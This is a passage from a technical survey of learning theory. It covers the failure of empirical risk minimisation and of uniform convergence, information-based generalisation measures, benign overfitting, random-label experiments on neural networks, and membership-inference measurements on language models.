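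In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) construct, for every $m$, a problem in $6m$ dimensions with a unique minimiser. With probability at least 1/2, every hypothesis whose training loss is within order $m^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has an excess risk above a constant that does not depend on $m$. When this happens, any hypothesis with a lower excess risk must have a training loss above the minimum by at least that order.

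The difficulty is that the bad vector depends on the sample, so the loss cannot favour it in advance. Adding a random linear term to Feldman's loss does not help, because linear losses on the ball have uniform convergence in any dimension. Burla and Livni instead split $h$ into two parts, which they call the message and the code. In the simplified version of their construction, each example is a number between 1 and $2m^2$:

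- The loss rewards raising the message coordinate that belongs to the example's number, so the minimiser's message part lists the numbers in the sample.
- The code part has a loss like Feldman's. For each possible sample there is a vector that no example in that sample penalises, while every other example does.
- A convex term links the two parts. It is a maximum over all possible samples, and if the message lists the sample $S$, the maximum is at $S$. The cheapest way to lower it is then to move the code part towards the bad vector for $S$.

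An ERM for thresholds can encode its sample in its output but need not, whereas here the loss forces the minimiser to record the sample. If no number occurs twice, a membership test that checks the recorded list recognises every training example and wrongly accepts a fresh example with probability only $1/(2m)$.

The losses are strongly convex, but $\lambda$ is of order $m^{-3/2}$, so the stability bound $2/(\lambda m)$ is of order $\sqrt m$ and therefore vacuous. The regularised learner also gets within order $m^{-1/2}$ of the minimum training loss, and it succeeds on every convex problem. It is still an open question whether there is some problem on which all hypotheses with training loss between $m^{-3/2}$ and $m^{-1/2}$ above the minimum fail. For 10,000 examples, this range is from about 0.000001 to 0.01.

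Full-batch gradient descent overfits such problems if run long enough. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, its training loss is within order $\eta + 1/(\eta T)$ of the minimum. Burla and Livni show that gradient descent's excess risk can reach a constant once $\eta T$ is of order $m^{3/2}$. For shorter runs with $\eta T > \sqrt m$, they prove a lower bound on this risk of order $\sqrt{\eta T/m^{3/2}}$. Earlier examples of overfitting through long training needed exponentially many steps.

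With $m = 10{,}000$ examples, a learner that takes $T = 10^8$ steps of size $\eta = 10^{-6}$ has $\eta T = 100$ and an excess risk of order 0.01, which is the best possible order for that many examples. The excess risk can be of order 0.1 at $\eta T = 10{,}000$ and of constant order at $\eta T = 10^6$. The best known upper bound on the generalisation gap, of order $\eta\sqrt T + \eta T/m$, is vacuous at $\eta T = 10{,}000$, so exactly how the excess risk grows with $\eta T$ is unknown.

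These results concern worst-case problems, and the minimiser does well on many convex problems. But SGD and regularised ERM succeed on the worst-case problems too, so their success cannot come from a property that all minimisers of convex training losses share.

### Does uniform generalisation explain these successes?

The regularised learner's stability concerns only the loss it minimises, so its variational information $J$ can still be large. For example, suppose the $d$ coordinates of each example $z$ are independently $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, and the loss is $\|h-z\|^2$. This loss is 4-Lipschitz on the ball, but rescaling it does not affect $J$. The only ERM returns the sample average. With $m=100$, its expected training loss is 0.99 and its expected true risk is 1.01, while the lowest possible risk is 1. The expected generalisation gap is therefore 0.02 and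 the expected excess risk is 0.01, in any dimension.

If $d$ is a million, $J$ is nevertheless practically 1. The inner product of $h$ with a training example is about 0.01, and with a fresh one about 0. Both fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so a membership test with a cut-off at 0.005 is almost always correct. Adding the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|h\|^2$ only rescales the average, so $J$ stays the same.

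Uniform convergence holds in this problem. Since $\|h-z\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\langle h,z\rangle + 1$, the sample affects only the linear term, and the largest gap between empirical and true risk over the whole ball is at most $2/\sqrt m$ in expectation. An ordinary average of the sample still reveals the data it was computed from.

Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, uses the same loss with biased coordinates to show that accurate learners must share a lot of information with their samples. If a learner reaches an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ with $m$ examples on every distribution, then on some distribution

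$$I(S;h) \;\ge\; \tilde\Omega\Big(\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5m^6}\Big),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. For a learner with the best rate, $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt m$, this is $d/m^{7/2}$. Any bound on the gap of the form $\sqrt{I(S;h)/m}$ is then at least $\sqrt d/m^{9/4}$. With 100 examples, it is worse than the learner's actual rate of 0.1 from about $10^7$ dimensions on, and vacuous from about $10^9$. Livni proves the same lower bound for the sum of the information about individual examples, so looking at one example at a time does not remove the dependence on $d$.

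*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) shows that bounds based on mutual information, conditional mutual information and PAC-Bayes all fail to give the best rate for gradient descent on convex problems.

Adding noise to the learner's output can reduce $I(S;h)$, but in high dimensions it also destroys accuracy. Suppose we average 100 examples in a million dimensions and add independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. To bring $\sqrt{I(S;h)/(2m)}$ down to 0.1, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate. The noise vector then has a squared length of about 2,500, while the average itself lies in a ball of radius 1.

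Livni's theorem does not show that $J$ is large, because mutual information can grow without limit as $d$ increases, whereas $J$ cannot exceed 1. Suppose a learner runs SGD on its first $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and ignores the rest. Its expected excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$. A random training example is independent of the output unless it is one of those the learner used, so

$$J \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m}$$

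for every distribution and in every dimension. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a million examples, $J$ is at most 0.0001, while uniform convergence in a million dimensions would take about $10^8$ examples. So a learner can generalise uniformly and learn where uniform convergence fails, if it has more data than it needs for accuracy.

No learner can reduce $J$ much further. Livni's proof builds on attacks from privacy research, and a similar attack bounds $J$. Take the linear loss $-\langle h,z\rangle$ and examples with independent coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$, as before, but let coordinate $j$ have mean $\theta_j = \mu_j/\sqrt d$. Draw each $\mu_j$ from a density proportional to $(1-\mu^2)^{s-1}$ on $[-1,1]$. Then every learner satisfies

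$$\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^m\langle h,\,z_i-\theta\rangle \;=\; 2s\,\mathbb E\langle h,\theta\rangle.$$

To prove this, let $x_i = \pm1$ be the sign of coordinate $j$ in example $i$. The derivative of $\mathbb E[h_j]$ with respect to $\mu_j$ is $\mathbb E[h_j\sum_i(x_i-\mu_j)]/(1-\mu_j^2)$. Multiplying by $1-\mu_j^2$ and the density, then integrating by parts, gives the identity for one coordinate.

The right-hand side measures how well the learner performs, since the best hypothesis points along $\theta$. The left-hand side measures how strongly the output correlates with the training examples. Setting $s \approx 1/(8\varepsilon^2)$ gives $\theta$ a length of about $2\varepsilon$. A learner with excess risk at most $\varepsilon$ then has $\mathbb E\langle h,\theta\rangle$ of at least about $\varepsilon$, so its correlations with the training examples add up to at least about $1/(4\varepsilon)$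 on average.

If $d$ is much larger than $m^2$, the vectors $z_i-\theta$ are nearly perpendicular, so the squares of these correlations add up to at most about 1. The total can then reach $1/(4\varepsilon)$ only if many examples contribute. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, on average at least about $1/(64\varepsilon^2)$ examples have a correlation above $1/(8\varepsilon m)$, a level that fresh examples almost never reach. Hence, for some distribution,

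$$J \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{64\,\varepsilon^2m}.$$

This matches the upper bound except for the factor of 64. If a learner reaches the rate $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt m$ on every distribution, its learning capacity in infinitely many dimensions is at least about 1/64, however much data it has. Uniform generalisation therefore cannot explain why SGD and regularised ERM need so few examples.

### Low excess risk without a small gap

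The expected excess risk is the expected gap plus the expected training loss of $h$ minus that of $h^*$. In the averaging example, the gap is 0.02 and the average's training loss is 0.01 lower than that of $h^*$, so its excess risk is 0.01. For any ERM, the expected gap is at least as large as the expected excess risk, so Burla and Livni's minimiser, which has a large excess risk, must also have a large gap.

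The proof for SGD bounds only the sum of the two terms. It uses the loss of $h_t$ on $z_t$ before the learner has trained on $z_t$, and does not limit the loss of the final average on the same example. Burla and Livni note that SGD can learn at the best possible rate without coming near the lowest training loss. If SGD's training loss is higher than that of $h^*$ by 0.3, say, its expected gap must be about $-0.3$, so it does worse on its own training examples than on fresh ones. A bound on the size of the gap, whether from uniform convergence, stability or information, cannot be small for such a learner, even though its true risk is close to the best possible.

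## Does it help to count only the learner's own outputs?

A neural network's hypothesis class contains many networks that training never finds. We could try to exclude them by applying uniform convergence only to the hypotheses that the learner outputs on the data at hand. Theorists usually do this indirectly, by observing that SGD finds weights with some property, such as lying close to their starting values, and deriving a bound for all networks with that property. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first measured how such bounds behave and then asked whether any bound of this type could succeed.

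### Bounds that grow with the sample

They trained fully connected networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They ran SGD on one image at a time and stopped when the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10, so networks trained on different amounts of data all met the same criterion. The margin is the score of the correct digit minus the highest score of any other digit.

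The test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, with 16 times as much data, the test error falls to about 30% of its original value and the bounds become more than six times as large.

The bounds multiply $1/\sqrt m$ by quantities that depend on the weights and grow with $m$. One is the distance of the weights from their starting values, which grew as $m^{0.4}$ or faster. Another is the product of the layers' spectral norms (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector), which grew roughly in proportion to $m$. Bounds based on the number of parameters are enormous, but they shrink as $1/\sqrt m$.

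Measuring distances from some other point in the region that SGD explores would not help, because two networks with the same starting weights and independent training samples also end up further apart as $m$ grows. The region widens even though all the networks on the straight line between the two have the same test error.

The result depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$, still more slowly than the test error, at $m^{-0.44}$. For a fixed sample of 16,384 images, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude and slightly lowered the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that SGD picks up noise from the sample that raises the bounds without harming the predictions.

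### The tightest bound of this type

To rule out the possibility that the published bounds simply used too large a class, they defined the smallest class that could work. Fix any random choices, such as the starting weights, and let $h_S$ be the learner's output on the sample $S$. Choose a set $\mathcal T$ of typical samples that has probability at least $1-\delta$. The tightest learner-dependent uniform convergence bound is

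$$\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}(m,\delta) \;=\; \min_{\mathcal T}\;\sup_{S\in\mathcal T}\;\sup_{\tilde S\in\mathcal T}\;\big|L_D(h_{\tilde S})-L_S(h_{\tilde S})\big|.$$

Any two-sided uniform convergence bound that covers the learner's typical outputs is at least this large, whatever class it uses.

An ordinary guarantee compares each hypothesis with the sample that produced it, so that $S=\tilde S$. Here we must compare it with every typical sample. We may discard a fraction $\delta$ of all samples, but we must discard the same ones for every hypothesis. If each hypothesis has its own bad sample, we could have to discard nearly all samples.

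### A linear classifier with many noisy inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this happens for a simple learner. Each input has two parts, $x = (x_1,x_2)$. The first part is the signal, $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The second part is noise, independent of the label, made up of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32.

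The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise the score $y\,\langle w,x\rangle$ on each training example. Its weights are then

$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_{2,i},$$

where $x_{2,i}$ is the noise part of example $i$. The classifier is right when the score is positive. On every example the signal contributes $4m\|u\|^2 = 4$. The noise contributes about 32 on a training example, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise vector. On a fresh example it contributes about 0.

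| Example | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training sample | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Fresh | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| From the training sample, with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The other $m-1$ noise vectors (or $m$, for a fresh example) make these scores fluctuate with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With $m=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the standard deviation is 1.0, the training error is zero and the test error is about 0.004%. With $D=100{,}000$, the standard deviation is 3.2 and the test error is about 11%.

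Let $S'$ be the sample $S$ with all its noise vectors negated. The classifier $h_S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong. But Gaussian noise has the same distribution after negation, so $S'$ is just as likely a sample as $S$. Whatever set $\mathcal T$ we choose, a random $S$ falls outside it with probability at most $\delta$, and so does $S'$. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, both samples are in $\mathcal T$, the true error of $h_S$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$, and $h_S$ misclassifies all of $S'$. If $\delta<1/4$, at least one such sample exists, and therefore

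$$\varepsilon_{\text{alg}} \;\ge\; |L_D(h_S)-L_{S'}(h_S)| \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

This requires $D$ to be of order $m\ln m$ or more. A bound that depends on the hypothesis also fails, because for most samples its value at $h_S$ must cover the error on $S'$.

In this example the test error rises with $m$ if $D$ stays fixed, because more examples add more noise to $w_2$. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact of giving the learner the exact signal direction. If the learner had to estimate the boundary in $K$ dimensions, that would add an error of order $\sqrt{K/m}$, which falls with $m$ and dominates if $D$ is large enough.

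### Two spheres

The second example uses an ordinary network and has no separate noisy inputs. The data are points in 1,000 dimensions, spread uniformly over two spheres around the origin with radii 1 and 1.1, and labelled by which sphere they are on. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on $m$ points, with $m$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell as $m^{-0.5}$.

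The bad sample comes from moving each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and swapping its label. The network misclassified every point in this projected sample, even when there were 60,000. Plots show the decision boundary bending around each training point far enough to take in the nearest point of the other sphere, with no such pattern around test points. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) formalises the same case, with probability $q$ for one class and $1-q$ for the other. Projection exchanges the two classes, so the projected sample has the right distribution only if $q=1/2$.

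Earlier work on the same spheres showed that slightly moving a correctly classified test point often makes the network misclassify it. Such adversarial examples do not suffice here because the misclassified points must correspond to the training points and together look like an ordinary sample (*Explaining generalization in deep learning*, 2021).

This failure depends on the set-up. When the outer sphere has radius 2, SGD learns to separate the spheres perfectly and makes no errors on the projected sample either. When there are too many training points for the size of the network, it no longer misclassifies every projected point. The results also do not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Nagarajan and Kolter do have a full proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, where $D$ need only be of order $\ln m$.

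### Is uniform generalisation any better?

The linear classifier does not generalise uniformly, even though uniform generalisation concerns only what the learner outputs. It generalises for classification error but not for every loss. With $m=1{,}000$ and $D=100{,}000$, the noise part of the score, $y\langle w_2,x_2\rangle$, is about 32 on training examples and about 0 on fresh ones, with a standard deviation of 3.2. We can define a parametric loss that is 1 if this number exceeds 16 and 0 otherwise. The cut-off is five standard deviations from either value, so the average loss is practically 1 on the training sample and practically 0 on fresh data. The variational information $J$ is therefore above 0.999999.

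The gap also appears with a loss often used in margin-based analyses, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score rises to $\gamma$. For $\gamma\le1$ the gap is small when $D$ is large enough, but for $\gamma=20$ the loss is practically 0 on the training sample and about 0.8 on fresh examples.

The bad sample gives another membership test, which needs only the predicted labels. If the classifier mislabels an example after its noise is negated, the example was probably in the training sample. More generally, let $T$ be a fixed map on examples that preserves the distribution $D$, and suppose that $h_S$ misclassifies $T(z)$ for every training example $z$. The loss $\ell'(h,z)=\ell(h,T(z))$ is parametric, averages 1 on the training sample, and has true risk $L_D(h_S)$. Hence $J\ge1-\varepsilon$ if the expected true error is at most $\varepsilon$.

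The projection between the spheres is such a map. If the runs Nagarajan and Kolter observed are typical, the variational information of the sphere network is at least one minus its test error, so uniform generalisation fails along with uniform convergence in their examples.

The implication does need a map that acts on one example at a time. Suppose the inputs are uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner already knows the correct labels. It returns them, except that it flips the label at the $m-1$ points

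$$p_i = x_i+x_{i+1} \pmod 1, \qquad i=1,\dots,m-1.$$

Its training error and true error are both 0. The flipped points together give no information about $x_1$, or about any other single input, so $J$ is exactly 0. But $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ and $x_1$ are $m$ independent uniform numbers, so they form a sample as typical as the original, and the hypothesis is wrong on all but one of its points. Therefore $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}\ge1-1/m$, and uniform generalisation holds under this distribution although even the tightest uniform convergence bound is vacuous. Uniform generalisation fails for the same learner under some other distributions. For example, if the inputs come from a large finite pool of numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, each flipped point reveals two training inputs and $J$ is close to 1.

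### Good classifiers that look bad

In these examples, uniform convergence fails because a good classifier performs badly on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that this kind of failure is harmless, because to certify a learner we need to know only that bad classifiers rarely perform well on the training data.

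*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that the argument cannot be extended to one-sided bounds, which limit only $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$. Suppose the learner's true risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, and let $\mathcal T$ be the set of samples where this holds. Then $L_D(h)-L_S(h)\le L_D(h)\le\varepsilon$ for every output $h$ on $\mathcal T$ and every sample $S$. This one-sided bound exists whenever the learner works, but it doesn't explain why the learner works, because choosing $\mathcal T$ requires already knowing that the true risk is small.

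Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument is restricted to two-sided bounds. They defend the restriction by arguing that known proof techniques control both directions, and they show that this includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction only.

One-sided bounds also fail for classes defined by a margin, as the linear classifier shows. Its weight vector has length $6\sqrt m$ and its training scores are about 36. Reversing the signal part $w_1$ while keeping $w_2$ leaves the length unchanged and lowers the training scores to $32-4=28$. The reversed classifier keeps 78% of the margin and makes no training errors, but its score on fresh examples is about −4, so with $D=1{,}000{,}000$ it is wrong on practically all of them. If we delete the signal part instead, the classifier keeps 94% of the margin per unit of length but guesses at random. No useful guarantee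 can cover every classifier with 94% of the margin that this learner achieves. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) studies the same distinction between a large margin and the largest possible one.

### Analysing a surrogate

If we delete the noise part $w_2$ instead, the classifier still works, and its $J$ is 0 because $w_1$ does not depend on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks similarly have a simple part that determines most predictions and small fluctuations that depend on the sample. They suggest that researchers who obtained good bounds for compressed or randomised networks may have succeeded by suppressing the fluctuations. But they note that a bound for the classifier without $w_2$ does not explain why the original generalises.

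Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offer a way to connect the two. For any surrogate hypothesis $Q$, which may depend on the sample, the expected gap of $h$ is

$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_D(Q)] \;+\; \mathbb E[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)] \;+\; \mathbb E[L_S(Q)-L_S(h)].$$

The middle term is the gap of the surrogate, which uniform convergence may bound. The outer terms measure how much the true risk and the training risk change when we replace $h$ by $Q$, and they need a separate argument. For the linear classifier with $w_2$ deleted, the last two terms are 0. The first is the error that the noise adds on fresh examples, which we have to calculate directly.

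One general way to build a surrogate is to forget part of the training data and average over what it could have been. Negrea and colleagues apply this to strings of $2d$ random bits, labelled by whether at most half the bits are ones. Their learner labels every string correctly except the opposites of the training strings, in which every bit is flipped. Its true error is at most $m/2^{2d}$, but uniform convergence over its outputs gives a bound close to 1. The surrogate redraws the first $k$ bits of each training string at random, so it errs on the exact opposite of a training string with probability only about $2^{-k}$. Its true risk is on average the same as the learner's. With 1,000 training strings of 1,000 bits, redrawing the first 25 bits of each gives a bound of about 0.0016 on the expected gap.

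The surrogate's $J$ is still close to 1, because the remaining 975 bits of each error are enough to identify the training string it came from.

### Fitting noisy labels perfectly

Large networks often reach zero training error even when some labels are wrong, and still predict well. Theorists call this benign overfitting if the true risk approaches the lowest possible. No small bound on the gap between training and true error can explain it. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the true error is at least 0.1 while the training error is 0, so the gap and $J$ are both at least 0.1. A successful bound on the gap would fall to the noise level.

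Much of the research concerns linear regression with squared error, which has no upper limit. The label is $y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$. If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the sample exactly, and the learner returns the shortest one. Zhou and colleagues study a case with a few signal features of variance 1 and a very large number of junk features, which don't affect the label and have total variance $\lambda$.

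In the limit of infinitely many junk features, the junk parts of the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, and each has squared length $\lambda$. The learner can store the noise of each label along that example's own junk direction. The junk part of a fresh input is perpendicular to all of these directions, so the stored noise doesn't affect its prediction. The signal weights equal those of ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights. If $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $m$, the true risk approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible.

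The weight vector needs a squared length of about $\sigma^2m/\lambda$ to store the noise, so it grows with the sample size. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap among all vectors at most as long as the learner's output tends to infinity, roughly as $\sqrt{m/\lambda}$. They conjectured that the one-sided gap also tends to infinity, and in 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues proved this for any positive number of signal features.

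Counting only the learner's own outputs still gives a bound of at least $3\sigma^2$, three times the actual gap. Suppose there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise. If we negate the junk features of the whole sample and train again, the new weights predict $-y$ for each original example. Their squared error on the original sample averages $4\sigma^2$, but their true risk is $\sigma^2$. The same argument covers other learners that fit the sample exactly, including the one that minimises the sum of absolute weights.

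Uniform stability also fails. If we replace one training example, the learner no longer stores the noise in the original example's label, so its squared error on that example rises from 0 to about the square of that noise. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* sketches a proof that the stability measure it studies also cannot be small in regression problems of this type.

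Negrea and colleagues analyse least-norm regression using a surrogate, the shortest vector that fits the labels with their noise removed. This vector is a projection of $w^*$, so it is never longer than $w^*$. Uniform convergence therefore holds for the surrogate if the covariance of the features meets suitable conditions. The surrogate's training loss is about $\sigma^2$ above the learner's, and in the limit this difference accounts for the whole gap between the learner's true risk and its training loss. The difference in true risk between the learner and the surrogate tends to 0, by a direct calculation that does not use uniform convergence.

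### Counting only hypotheses that fit the sample

Zhou and colleagues propose another solution, which is to consider only weight vectors with zero training error, so that the class depends on the sample. Classical bounds for the realisable case already apply only to hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly. For such hypotheses, a bound on how far the true risk exceeds the training error is also a two-sided bound, because a training error of zero cannot exceed the true risk.

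For the junk-feature problem, they show that the largest true risk among all vectors that fit the sample exactly and are at most $\alpha$ times as long as the shortest one tends to

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

For $\alpha=1$ this is the noise level $\sigma^2$, so uniform convergence proves that the least-norm learner succeeds. It also covers solutions that a training method might find by stopping slightly short of the minimum norm. For example, a solution whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit.

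The case of one signal feature shows where the formula comes from. Changing that feature's weight by $a$ adds $a^2$ to the true risk. To keep fitting the sample, the junk weights must cancel the change on every training example, which adds about $a^2m/\lambda$ to the squared length. The length limit allows an increase of only $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2m/\lambda$, so $a^2$ is at most $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2$. Adding the noise level $\sigma^2$ gives a true risk of at most $\alpha^2\sigma^2$.

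The constants have to be exact for this to work. An earlier general theorem gives a bound of the same form, but with a factor of $200{,}000\,\ln^3m$. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, removed the factor for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Their bound uses the Gaussian width of a set of vectors, which is the average over random Gaussian vectors $g$ of the largest $|\langle w,g\rangle|$ in the set. It measures how well some member of the set can match pure noise. For vectors of length at most $B$ that fit the sample exactly, the bound becomes

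$$L_D(w) \;\le\; (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{m},$$

where $\gamma$ tends to 0 as $m$ grows. A refined version leaves a small number of features out of $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$. Leaving out the signal features in the junk-feature problem gives $B^2\lambda/m$, which is $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ if $B$ is $\alpha$ times the length of the shortest solution.

Koehler and colleagues then bound the length of the shortest solution, and obtain a true risk of at most about

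$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\lambda/m}\Big)^2$$

in the junk-feature case. With 10,000 examples, $\lambda=25$ and $\|w^*\|=\sigma$, this is $1.10\sigma^2$. Overfitting is benign if the number of signal features and $\lambda$ are both small compared with $m$, and the number of junk features is large compared with $m$. For general covariances, their conditions are slightly weaker than those of the direct analysis that Peter Bartlett and colleagues published in 2020.

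These are asymptotic statements. The proof shows only that a constant in $\gamma$ is at most 66, and with a value of 66 the theorem does not yet apply at 10,000 examples when $\delta=0.05$. The proof also relies on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold much more widely, but they left the question open.

Unlike the surrogate method, this approach explains the learner's success by the length of its weights. Koehler and colleagues point out that the surrogate analysis does not cover other short solutions. But the amount of extra length that is safe varies from problem to problem. In the classification example, a weight vector 6% longer than the learner's can reach the same training scores without using the signal.

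### Bounds computed from the fitted model alone

Bartlett and Long ask whether we can compute a good bound from the fitted model without assumptions about the distribution. They consider any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the learned weights, the sample size $m$ and $\delta$, and is valid for a broad set of distributions without heavy tails. The bound must not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample size increases by up to a factor of two. They prove that for least-norm regression every such bound is sometimes very loose. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the learner's excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ with high probability, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

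The proof compares two settings that produce the same fitted models. In the first, the inputs are Gaussian with many features, no input ever occurs twice, and overfitting is benign. In the second, $2m$ inputs are drawn from that Gaussian distribution in advance, and every example, in training and afterwards, uses one of them with a new noisy label. When $m$ is 10,000, it takes about 13,900 draws from the 20,000 inputs to get 10,000 distinct ones.

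The least-norm learner fits the average label of any repeated input, so its output depends only on the distinct inputs and their average labels. In the first world, each label is also an average of a random number of noisy labels, so that the samples match exactly. But overfitting is harmful in the second world. About 35% of future examples use an input that occurred exactly once in training, and for these the learner predicts the noisy training label. This alone adds $0.35\sigma^2$ to the risk, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single noisy label. A valid bound has to allow for this, and since it is computed from the same weights in both worlds, it has to be just as large in the first. The two sample sizes differ by less than a factor of two, which is why the theorem needs its condition on how the bound changes with $m$.

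The theorem does not rule out the bounds of Koehler and colleagues, because those bounds use the training error. In the second world, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no function can fit them all, and the training error is about $0.28\sigma^2$, compared with 0 in the first world. A bound that applies only to weights with zero training error therefore need not cover the second world.

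## What can be guaranteed for trained neural networks?

Bartlett and Long's theorem shows that a good bound for least-norm regression must depend on more than the fitted weights. An earlier experiment had already shown that a useful guarantee for neural networks must depend on the data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on ordinary data and then on a copy with each true label replaced by a random one.

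### Random labels

They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. For the runs in the table, they switched off explicit regularisation such as weight decay and dropout. Inception is a family of convolutional networks, and the small version has 1.65 million weights. The perceptron is a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units each.

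| Data | Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | perceptron | true | 100% | 52.39% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | perceptron | random | 100% | 10.48% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.95 |

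With random labels, no method can beat guessing on new images, so the test accuracies of 10% and 0.1% are expected. The training accuracies were surprising because the same optimiser with the same settings fitted the random labels, taking longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased.

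Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with only $2m+d$ weights can give any outputs to any $m$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. To build it, we choose a direction in which all the inputs have different projections and sort the inputs by projection. Each of the $m$ hidden units receives the projection, and unit $j$ switches on just before the $j$-th input. The first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one after another to produce the outputs we want. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough.

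The random-label runs are ordinary training under a distribution in which the label is independent of the image. The expected gap there is about 0.9 for ten classes, so the learning capacity of ordinary training at this sample size is at least about 0.9. For Inception V3 on ImageNet it is at least about 0.95. Any bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on the training procedure and the sample size must be at least this large, even if it covers only the 0–1 loss. The same is true of uniform stability, where $\beta$ for the 0–1 loss must be at least 0.9 because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and does not change with the labels.

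A network of fixed size and precision still satisfies the 2015 definition, which concerns only what happens as $m$ grows. But for the small Inception network with 32-bit weights, the bound for finite classes doesn't fall to 0.1 until there are about 1.8 billion training images.

### How large is J on natural data?

The experiment does not show whether $J$ is small on the data people use in practice. We cannot compute $J$ for a real network, but the advantage of any membership test is a lower bound on $J$.

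The simplest test accepts an image if the network classifies it correctly, and its advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy. From the accuracies in the table, $J$ with true labels is therefore at least 0.14 for the small Inception network, 0.48 for the perceptron and 0.40 for Inception V3. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, its training accuracy was 92.18% and its test accuracy 77.84%, so the lower bound falls to 0.14.

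Stronger tests compare the target model with others trained the same way. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. For each example, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the example and some without, and records their losses on it. The attacker then checks which group the target model's loss resembles more.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on text from C4, a large collection of web pages, with up to 50 million documents per model. Each attack used 128 reference models. For the main comparison, they trained with one pass over about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common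 guideline for efficient training.

They report the area under the curve (AUC) of the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of false ones, as the attacker varies the cut-off. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. To convert it, suppose that the advantage never exceeds $a$ at any cut-off. Then the curve lies below both 1 and the line $x+a$, and the area is at most $\tfrac12+a-\tfrac{a^2}{2}$. Solving for $a$ gives

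$$a \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})}.$$

| Weights | Training | AUC | Advantage at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | one pass | 0.699 | 0.22 |
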